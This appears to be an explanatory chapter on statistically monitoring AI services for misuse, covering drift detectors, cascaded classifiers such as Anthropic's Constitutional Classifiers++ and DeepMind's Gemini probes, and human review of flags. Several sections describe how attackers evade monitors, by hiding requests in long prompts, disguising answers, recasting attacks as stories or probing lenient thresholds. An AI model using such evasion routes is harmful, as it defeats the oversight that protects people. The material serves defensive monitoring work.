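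E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, deal with lost stakes by giving a new gambler one unit every day:

M(t) = (M(t−1) + 1) × L(t)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts formula, except that L(t) doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio. It can be any factor that is never negative and averages at most 1, given the past, while nothing has changed. The operator raises an alarm when the gamblers' total, M, reaches 1/α, and the average run length is then at least 1/α. This holds because the gamblers receive one unit a day and can't profit on average, so their expected total at the alarm is at most the expected number of days. That total is at least 1/α, so the expected number of days is too. For example, an alarm threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 days.

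For a monitor, L(t) could be 1 + λ × (share of traffic flagged − limit), where λ is a small fixed stake. The guarantee then requires only that the expected share stays at or below the limit while nothing is wrong. Daily shares can vary, depend on each other and have any distribution. Shin and colleagues applied this kind of detector to eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They treated an average points difference of −1 or worse as normal and looked for a rise above +1, with a run length of at least 1,000 games. The detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. Detectors with such a broad guarantee usually react later than a CUSUM built for the right distributions.

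*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns which feature to bet on. Its factor is 1 + λ × r(t), where r(t) compares the latest item with the average of a calibration set on whichever feature currently looks most likely to have changed. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions as features. The researchers tested this version on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The language model arrived at a question about ambiance, and its monitor detected the change faster than every other monitor except one that was given the true change in advance.

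Their proof covers only very large calibration sets, although 30 items were enough to control false alarms in their tests. Thirty would be too few for a rare signal, such as a flag on 0.1% of traffic.

### A few human labels and many from a model

Flag counts can change even when the monitor's error rate does not. Zhang and colleagues' method, Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring, tracks the errors directly, using a judge model's labels corrected with a small human-labelled sample. It estimates the average error rate since monitoring began and calculates a lower confidence bound for it. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance that the operator chooses.

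The guarantee is stricter than an average run length. If the true running average never exceeds the limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δS + δT, where δS and δT are the allowed chances of error in the original rate's bound and the running bound. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 5% and 20%, for a total of 25%. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the judge is, if the human labels are correct and come from a random sample.

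In the language-model experiment, the researchers monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered test questions. Each step supplied one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that the model couldn't answer. The running error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the true labels.

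That saves 30 steps out of a delay of 250, a modest gain for 15 extra judgments per step. The judge's quality mattered more. With the weakest judge, a 3-billion-parameter model, the average alarm came at step 509, and with GPT-4.1 it came at step 450. These figures include an adjustment that gives the judge less weight when its labels track the true ones poorly. Without it, the alarms came 11 to 21 steps later.

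The running average responds slowly to a change in a service that has worked well for a long time. Suppose the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% after a good year, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average since the start won't exceed 15% until another year has passed. An operator can restart the average every month, but each restart brings a new 25% chance of a false alarm unless the operator also tightens the settings. This tension arises more generally because, as Shin and colleagues note, capping the chance of ever having a false alarm makes the detection delay grow with the time before the change, whereas guaranteeing the run length doesn't.

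Labeling a random sample of all traffic in the running example would turn up almost no misuse, so the sample's error rate would not measure how much misuse the detector misses. The method is better suited to flagged cases, where it could detect a rise in the share of flags that are wrong.

### Seasons and slow change

Many services get more traffic on weekdays. Suppose flags average 110 a day on weekdays and 75 at weekends, or 100 a day overall. A CUSUM that compares every day with 100 climbs from Monday to Friday and raises a false alarm roughly every six weeks. Comparing each day with the usual count and spread for that day of the week corrects for this pattern.

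Yearly patterns are harder because a two-year-old service has data from only two Septembers. Its operator can use last year's rise as a forecast, or compare university users with similar users outside term. An e-detector is another option, since its baseline may vary from day to day. If the operator sets the limit just above the September level, an ordinary September won't break the guarantee. But with that limit, the detector will miss a real rise in July that stays below the September level.

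CUSUM detects gradual change better than a single-day rule does. If flags rise by one a day, with no chance variation, the sum passes 5 on day 15, when the count has reached 115. The standard tables assume a sudden shift, but the software in *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) also calculates run lengths when the average drifts.

The greater danger is a baseline that moves with the traffic. Suppose the operator recalculates the average every day from the previous 30 days, and daily flags rise by one every five days. The baseline then stays only about three flags behind the current level, less than the five that k subtracts each day, so the chart could go months without an alarm even though daily flags are on course to double in 500 days. A self-adjusting threshold hides a trend in the same way, so its operator should run the CUSUM on the threshold itself or on the flags from a fixed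 threshold kept in the background.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or face users who adapt. A reasonable compromise is to keep each baseline fixed until someone has investigated a change and approved a replacement baseline.

### Finding out what changed

An alarm on the flag count shows only that the count no longer fits its baseline. The cause could be a change in benign traffic, the monitored model, the detector or the amount of misuse, and each needs a different response.

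The operator can separate these causes with a few tests. Re-scoring stored benign transcripts tests the detector alone, because the transcripts don't change. Running stored benign prompts through the current model and scoring the new answers tests the model and the detector together. Sending known misuse through the system shows whether the monitor still catches it. Breaking down live flags by customer, language or type of task shows where the change is, and reading some of the newly flagged cases shows whether they are harmful.

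| Result of the checks | Probable change | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Stored benign transcripts get different scores | Detector | Restore the old version, or recalibrate the new one before using its flags |
| Stored transcripts keep their scores, but new answers to the same benign prompts score differently | Monitored model | Reset the threshold on the new answers and measure detection again |
| Planted harmful cases score lower, while benign scores stay the same | How the detector or the model handles harmful requests | Repair or retrain the detector, and lower the threshold meanwhile if reviewers can cope |
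| All test sets keep their scores, and the extra flags are harmless | Benign traffic | Recalibrate on recent benign traffic, or fix the cause in the affected segment |
| All test sets keep their scores, and the extra flags are harmful | Misuse | Keep the threshold, investigate the accounts and add review capacity |

To test a probe by itself, the operator has to store the model's activations as well as the text.

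Li tested a fixed reference set of 200 human-rated items on language-model judges that grade answer quality. The current judge re-scored one reference item for every five new items. Changes in the product can't affect the reference items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. Li attributed the main alarm to the judge if the reference-set alarm came before it or within a fixed number of items after it.

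The rule worked when the reference set was large enough. After a real change of judge, from one version of Google's Gemini to another, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With 50 reference items, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 runs. That test was partly too easy, because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor detected only falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made a healthy product look worse. With a wait of up to 300 items after the main alarm, the rule correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other 10. With a wait of 50 items, it was wrong in 29 runs.

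In half of those 120 runs the product had also changed, and "judge" still counted as the right answer under the rule. An operator who repairs the detector should therefore repeat the other checks before closing the case. The operator can also avoid much of the wait by re-scoring the whole reference set as soon as an alarm sounds.

A breakdown by segment can reveal changes that the total hides. Suppose the running example's 10,000 daily flags come from 100 segments with 100 flags each, and one segment rises to 140. The total rises by only 0.4 of its standard deviation, and a one-sided CUSUM with an h of 5 takes about 60 days to detect the change. The segment itself rises by four standard deviations, which its own CUSUM detects in about two days. Running 100 of these CUSUMs would produce a false alarm about every nine days, but raising h to 9 extends that interval to about 520 days and the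 detection delay to only three days. In Li's tests, when quality fell on only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, while one that tracked each topic separately often did.

Tools that describe a change can shorten the search for its cause. Zhou and colleagues applied their method, which uses questions from a language model, to software that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They compared notes from before and after a known model update and found that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary text, which matched the rheumatologists' reports. But a monitor based on numerical representations of the text detected this broad change sooner. Zhou and colleagues also caution that such a description may identify something that merely accompanies the real cause.

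Some changes in misuse will pass all these checks. If users in the running example learn to halve the monitor's detection rate, a CUSUM for falling counts would take about two months to detect the loss of 40 flags a day, and a 0.4% rise in false alarms would cancel the fall. Planted cases that use the old methods wouldn't reveal the change either. The operator can find it only by testing new attack methods or by having people read conversations that the monitor didn't flag.

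## Cheap screening followed by stronger checks

A more capable monitor separates harmful from harmless traffic better than a weak one at any threshold, but running it on everything is expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of a service. A cascade avoids most of that expense by scoring all traffic with a cheap check, or screen, and sending only what scores above a low threshold to a more expensive second check. The second check, usually a larger model, decides what to flag, and its flags may then go to a person.

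The screen's threshold can be low because a false positive there uses some computation but doesn't interrupt anyone. The table shows what a screen with a d′ of 3 would pass on to the stronger checks in the running example, assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Share of benign traffic passed on | Conversations passed on a day | Harmful conversations passed on, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 75 |
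| 5% | 500,000 | 91 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 96 |
| 20% | 2,000,000 | 98 |

The average cost of checking a conversation is

cost = cost of the screen + share passed on × cost of the second check

If the screen costs almost nothing to run, sending 10% of traffic to the second check costs about a tenth as much as running that check on all traffic. Sending 20% doubles the cost and puts about three more harmful conversations a day through the second check.

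### Detection and false alarms across two stages

A cascade of this kind flags a conversation only if both checks do, so

TPR = screen's TPR × second check's TPR on the harmful cases it receives

FPR = screen's FPR × second check's FPR on the benign cases it receives

The second check's rates on conversations passed by the screen can differ from its rates on ordinary traffic, so using the ordinary-traffic rates to estimate the cascade's performance can be misleading. Suppose the screen passes 10% of benign conversations and 96% of harmful ones to the second check, which flags 0.1% of benign conversations and 80% of harmful ones when tested alone on ordinary traffic. Multiplying these rates gives an FPR of 0.01% and a detection rate of 77%. The second check alone would catch only 58% at the same FPR, so by this calculation the cascade appears cheaper to run and much more accurate.

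This multiplication is valid only if the two checks make unrelated errors. Both might wrongly flag a nurse's question about overdoses, for example. If their errors overlap like this, the benign conversations that reach the second check are the ones it is most likely to misclassify. The next table shows the effect when the two checks' scores are correlated to the same degree among benign conversations and among harmful ones.

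| Correlation between the two scores | FPR of the cascade | False alarms a day | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 1,000 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 0.068% | 6,800 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 0.099% | 9,900 | 80 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the cascade performs almost exactly as the second check would alone, at a fraction of the cost, so it is still worth using. But an operator who multiplied the two checks' false-alarm rates and hired reviewers for 1,000 false alarms a day would get nearly ten times as many.

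The remedy is to calibrate the whole cascade on benign traffic and count the false alarms that remain after the final check. This takes as many benign conversations as calibrating a single monitor, but most of them never reach the expensive model. To certify an FPR of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the operator screens 2,995 benign conversations and runs the second check on only about 300, because conversations that the screen clears can't become false alarms.

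### Misses that the second check never sees

The cascade can only detect misuse that its screen passes to the stronger check. If the screen clears 4% of harmful conversations, that 4% goes undetected even if the stronger check is perfect.

An attacker therefore has to beat only the weaker of the two checks. Suppose people find a way of phrasing harmful requests that lowers their average score on the screen from 3 standard deviations above the benign average to 1. With a threshold that sends 10% of benign traffic to the second check, the screen now sends on only 39% of the harmful requests. The second check might recognise 80% of those, but it never receives the other 61%. Improving the second check won't catch these missed requests, and they won't appear in its records, which contain only the cases that reached it.

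A screen may also be designed for the wrong kind of attack. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where 27,269 agents wrote about 137,000 posts and 346,000 comments in nine days. Social engineering, which works by persuasion or deceit, made up 31.9% of the attacks. Prompt injection, which plants instructions for another agent to obey, made up 3.7%. A screen that recognised only planted instructions would pass less than one attack in 25 to the stronger check, and improving that check would not recover the rest. Persuasion is also harder to recognise with little computation, since a manipulative post can use the same words as a sincere one.

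A screen is harder to evade when it flags a broader category of content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 safeguards began with a fast classifier that checked only whether the content concerned biology. An attacker can more easily make a request look innocent than make it look unrelated to biology. The drawback is that harmless biology content, such as students' homework, also goes to the second check.

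### Two thresholds on the screen

The screen can also decide the clearest cases at both ends. Kramár and colleagues use a rule with two thresholds on the score of a probe:

- At or below τ1, clear the request.
- At or above τ2, flag it.
- In between, let a larger language model decide.

The overall rates are then sums:

TPR = share of harmful cases above τ2 + share in between × larger model's TPR on those

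FPR = share of benign cases above τ2 + share in between × larger model's FPR on those

When harm is rare, the upper threshold saves very little computation. In the running example, if the screen has a d′ of 3 and τ2 is set for an FPR of 0.01%, about 1,000 benign and 24 harmful conversations a day score above τ2. Sending them to the larger model would add only 0.1% to the million conversations it already reads, and it would probably clear many of the benign ones. The upper threshold makes more sense when a flag has to be immediate, or when the probe detects some attacks that the larger model misses.

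Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds by starting with every case assigned to the larger model. They then move cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing the end that adds less error per larger-model call avoided. Total error can fall at first because the probe is sometimes right where the larger model is wrong. This works better than a band of equal width on either side of a single threshold because mistakes at the two ends are not equally serious.

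If the budget falls between those of two pairs of thresholds, the operator could switch between the pairs at random. Kramár and colleagues advise caution about doing this to defend against misuse, because an attacker can repeat a request until the random choice selects the more lenient pair and the request gets through. The setting with the lowest error does not require random switching.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

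Anthropic's cascade is one of the best documented. Constitutional Classifiers are monitors trained on synthetic examples written to fit a list of rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version had one classifier for prompts and another that read the model's answers without the prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get around it by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt.

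Such disguises make the model less capable, which limits the damage from a missed attack. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions when they were undisguised, but 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability less.

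Their first fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the older design. The next version was a cascade of two exchange classifiers, a screen followed by a second check about three times as large. The researchers set the second check's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in earlier tests, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second check.

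This cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second check accounted for a factor of three, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade itself. The screen then accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on everything.

The final version replaced the screen with a probe on the protected model's activations, which takes almost no compute to run. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check. As a fraction of the compute needed to run the second check once, the earlier cascade used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 per exchange, and the new one uses about 0.055. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

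The final version also keeps the probe's evidence when the second check runs. For an exchange that the probe passes on, the deciding score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Adding scores helps most when the two monitors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe and the small classifier agreed less in their rankings than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, although the second pair cost more to run. The measured benefit may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the same attacks they used to test them. Under the earlier formula for pooled scores, a single monitor with a d′ of 3 catches 46% of misuse at an FPR of 0.1%. Adding the scores of two such monitors catches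 65% at the same FPR if their scores have a correlation of 0.5, and 78% if the correlation is 0.2.

To red-team each system, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a single attack method that would work on eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

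| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. They discovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

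The evidence that the final version needs little compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is the most robust. At the older design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Between campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and began to give participants sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes were meant to make attackers more effective, so they probably didn't favour the later systems.

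Whether testers find a universal attack also depends on who is testing. Nobody in the paid programme found one that drew fully detailed answers from the two-stage cascade either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers also learned that software bugs can let attacks bypass the classifiers. A cascade has more parts to connect than a single monitor, so the operator should test the assembled system as well as each classifier.

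### What a flag rate leaves out

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the new system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting what users received. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for the 2025 system, a reduction of nearly 90%. But their own rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the reduction from that rate is about a third. The two-stage cascade refused less than the final version.

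All these figures are flag rates, which count correct flags and false alarms together:

flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Suppose a monitor flags 0.05% of the conversations in the running example, or 5,000 a day. If 100 conversations are harmful and it catches 80, then 4,920 flags are false alarms and precision is 1.6%. If 4,000 are harmful and it again catches 80% of them, then 3,200 flags are correct and precision is 64%. The flag rate is the same in both cases, but the FPR is 0.049% in the first and 0.018% in the second. To tell which case applies, the operator needs people to label a sample of the flags.

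When harm is rare, the flag rate puts a ceiling on the FPR, because benign users can't have triggered more flags than there were in total. Here, the FPR can't be much above 0.05%. But the flag rate doesn't measure misses, and it would fall if the monitor stopped recognising attacks. It can also differ between groups, as it did for nurses in the earlier example. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, even though all of them flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

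That calibration worked well on live traffic. Thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat led to refusals of only 0.036% to 0.073% of real queries. An operator can't count on the rate falling in the move from public to live data, since thresholds set on the Dolly prompts produced a higher rate than intended.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares this work with Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer of the model and judges the prompt and answer together. Google's reads one middle layer and judges only the prompt. Google's task is also harder, because companies testing their own defences ask many of the same questions as attackers.

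The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, misses 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. The data for choosing thresholds contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the threshold in effect minimised

(50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55

This puts the threshold where the slope of the ROC curve is 10, as in the earlier example where a miss was as bad as 10,000 false alarms. On a service where one request in 1,000 is an attack, the same weights imply that a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms. Reusing the 50 and the 5 at a different base rate therefore changes how bad a miss is assumed to be relative to a false alarm.

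An earlier draft of the study gave misses a weight of 1. With that weight, the probe that the researchers later selected flagged 0.21% of short ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. They raised the weight because they considered the miss rates too high, and they published both sets of results.

They also chose the thresholds on data that differed from the test data. The ordinary prompts used to set the thresholds were unrelated to coding, while those in the main test were all about coding. Long prompts and jailbreaks appeared only in the test. Multi-turn conversations appeared in the training and test data but not in the threshold data. This is a fairer test of how the thresholds would perform in deployment than a random split, which would have set them on the same kind of traffic as the test.

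The table compares the selected probe with two simpler probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge. The first three rows show false positive rates, and the rest show the share of attacks missed.

| Test set | Flash as judge | Selected probe | Plain attention probe | Averaging linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, short | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary prompts, long | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
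| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% |

The worst failures came from long prompts. The researchers surrounded a short request with whole code repositories, and the ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The averaging probe missed almost every attack in these long prompts, and the plain attention probe missed seven in eight. A probe that used only the highest-scoring token missed none but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe avoids both problems by scoring short windows of the prompt and keeping the highest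 score. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

A test on short prompts would not have revealed this. The plain attention probe matched Flash on short ordinary prompts and missed only slightly more of the short attacks. An operator could therefore have installed it as a screen, and it would have failed to pass most attacks hidden in long documents to the larger model.

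The selected probe had an error of 2.64% on the test data by the researchers' weighted measure, compared with 2.04% for Flash, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The cascade did better than either. It sent about 8% of cases to Flash, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The monitors' different weaknesses help explain the gain. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks, while Flash missed fewer attacks rewritten as stories.

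The size of that gain is uncertain because Kramár and colleagues show the cascade's error only in charts, where wide error bars overlap with those of the probe and of Flash. The 8% is also not a forecast for live traffic, because the test data contained thousands of jailbreaks and a service where attacks are rare would have a different share of doubtful cases. The false positive rates are high for a large service. At 0.7%, the selected probe alone would raise about 70,000 false alarms a day in the running example, so it is better suited to choosing what a stronger model reads than to blocking anyone.

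None of these methods stops a determined attacker, and Kramár and colleagues say theirs do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. For the stories in the last row, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each attack as part of a story. They counted an attack as successful only if the monitor let the prompt through and the answer was as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. This excludes stories that had lost their harmful content.

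They also gave an automated attacker ten rounds, telling it after each one whether it had passed the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. It did no better than with ten fresh attempts and no feedback, so repeated attempts helped this attacker more than learning did. Repeated attempts leave a trail that the operator may be able to use. If the service keeps the screen's scores for cleared requests, it can add them up by account and send a run of requests that scored just below τ1 to the second check.

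## Human review and measuring what was missed

A person who reviews flags is another detector, with a threshold of their own. If a reviewer clears a harmful conversation, the service has missed it just as if the monitor had never flagged it, so

service's detection rate = monitor's detection rate × share of flagged harmful cases that reviewers confirm

In the running example, a monitor with an FPR of 0.1% flags 80 of the day's 100 harmful conversations. If reviewers confirm 70% of those, the service catches 56. Perfect reviewers could catch the same number with the monitor's threshold raised from 3.09 to 3.78 standard deviations, and they would read about 800 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Reviewers' mistakes therefore reduce the number of harmful conversations caught just as a higher threshold would. Reviewers can't recover the 20 that the monitor didn't flag, because they never see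 them.

### Attention during a long shift

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s. He asked people to watch a hand that moved around a blank clock face in equal steps and to report its occasional double steps. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that detection dropped after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

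Researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers may start to demand stronger evidence before they report anything, or their d′ may fall, meaning they become worse at telling targets from other events. A review from the 1970s found that watchers consistently became stricter, while a fall in d′ was uncommon and amounted to about 20% when it occurred. But a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that d′ usually fell. Klein and Feltmate add that people may simply stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

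The cause matters to an operator because the remedies differ. The table shows how a reviewer with a d′ of 3 performs after each kind of decline, with values calculated from the normal distribution.

| Reviewer | Harmful cases confirmed | Benign cases wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the shift | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Threshold half a standard deviation stricter | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| d′ lower by a fifth | 81.6% | 6.7% |
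| Clears one case in ten without reading it | 84.0% | 6.0% |

A tired reviewer and one who has become stricter can have nearly the same detection rate, but wrongly confirmed cases fall sharply only for the stricter reviewer. Instructions and feedback might correct the strictness, whereas a tired reviewer needs a break. An operator who tracks only how many flags reviewers confirm can't tell whether a reviewer is tired or has become stricter.

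### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

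Experts also miss more in their normal work when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 planted cases in one sitting, so that half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

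The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%) than in the sitting (27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues attribute misses at low prevalence mainly to a stricter threshold. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the sitting was an experiment. But they presumably cared more about finding cancer in real patients, which should have reduced misses in the clinic.

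One kind of misuse can be rare even in a queue with plenty of other misuse. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees phishing every day may therefore miss the one request a month that concerns a pathogen.

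*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find this effect. Rare lesions were missed no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed misses more to drifting attention than to rarity itself. If they are right, a varied queue and shorter shifts might help more than telling reviewers to flag cases on weaker evidence.

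### From images to transcripts

None of these experiments involved reading an AI system's transcripts, and the vigilance results probably apply least to that task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared. A transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer dismisses it, so a moment's inattention doesn't necessarily cause a miss.

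The low-prevalence results are a closer match for human review, because a reviewer also decides when to stop looking. The prevalence a reviewer faces is the monitor's precision, which is 0.8% in the running example. But reading differs from searching an image, and a monitor that highlights a suspicious command leaves the reviewer less to search. Reviewers probably miss more when precision is low, but their miss rate may not be 30%.

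If the laboratory figures carried over fully, they would weaken the case for a low threshold. Raising the FPR from 0.01% to 0.1% increases daily flags from about 1,060 to 10,080, and the number of those that are harmful from 58 to 80. If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful conversations in the long queue and only 7% in the short one, they catch 56 in the long queue and 54 in the short one. They would read nearly ten times as many conversations to catch two more harmful ones. This is an extreme case, because precision in the short queue is still only 5.5%, and reviewers would probably miss more than 7% there.

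Researchers have found few remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In other work, asking people which item most resembled the target removed the effect, but it returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target. Asking reviewers to pick the most suspicious step in a transcript may therefore improve their search but still leave them too ready to clear the case.

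In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success with targets scattered through the work. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Some students also did 50 extra trials that all contained a T and gave feedback, while others did a block of 50 extra trials, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary targets than they did without the extra trials, with no measurable rise in false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, however, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Training reviewers on planted ransomware cases may therefore do little to help them detect fraud.

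Having a second person review each case doubles the work, and Becker and colleagues describe mixed results. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An AI service could reserve second reviews for the flags where a miss would do the most harm.

### Flags that someone else must investigate

Flags are sometimes reviewed by people at another organisation. In the United States, online services report suspected child sexual abuse material through the CyberTipline, and police officers decide which reports to investigate. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* found that the volume of reports overwhelms officers, but that their main difficulty is deciding which to pursue. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded a single illegal image, and officers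 cannot tell from the reports that investigating one would lead nowhere while investigating the other would uncover a child who is still being abused.

Some companies send careful, detailed reports, but many reports are low-quality, and the Stanford researchers suggest that executives may not want to spend engineers' time improving them. A company's false alarms also take up other people's time, so if it applies the cost rule using only its own costs, it will set the threshold too low. But raising the threshold wouldn't solve the officers' problem, because two reports with the same score and the same few facts would still look alike. Officers need more evidence in each report, such as what else the account did.

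### What two agent monitors found

Snowflake has published results from a review of 610 sessions that its agent monitor flagged on internal data. Reviewers examined the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

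Precision was 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved session is a correct flag. Most false alarms came from legitimate work that used the same techniques as an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing what the user was allowed to do. A stricter threshold on the same score may therefore remove real cases along with false alarms, and a record of each user's authorisation would probably help more.

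The company doesn't present these figures as the monitor's accuracy in service, because the monitor selected the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard. The confirmed cases include attempts that other controls blocked, so not all 21 detections were harmful outcomes.

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents for behaviour inconsistent with what the user intended. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts among tens of millions of runs, and none at the highest severity. That is at most about one alert in 10,000 runs, few enough for people to read them all.

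Neither company's figures measure how much its monitor missed. OpenAI's figures would be the same whether its agents misbehaved about 1,000 times and the monitor caught nearly every case, or they misbehaved 10,000 times and it caught a tenth. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity, which could mean that nothing that serious happened or that the monitor couldn't detect such cases.

### Why reviewing flags can't reveal misses

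Verification bias arises when the decision to check a case depends on the result of the test. Suppose reviewers in the running example read all 10,080 flags and correctly identify 80 harmful conversations. They would see the same flags whether the monitor missed 20 other harmful conversations, which would make its detection rate 80%, or 2,000, which would make it 3.8%.

If reviewers see only flagged cases, the detection rate calculated from their reviews is 100%, because every confirmed harmful case was flagged. Precision is unaffected, since it concerns only flagged cases. The false positive rate can also be estimated accurately when harm is rare, because counting unflagged traffic as benign introduces little error.

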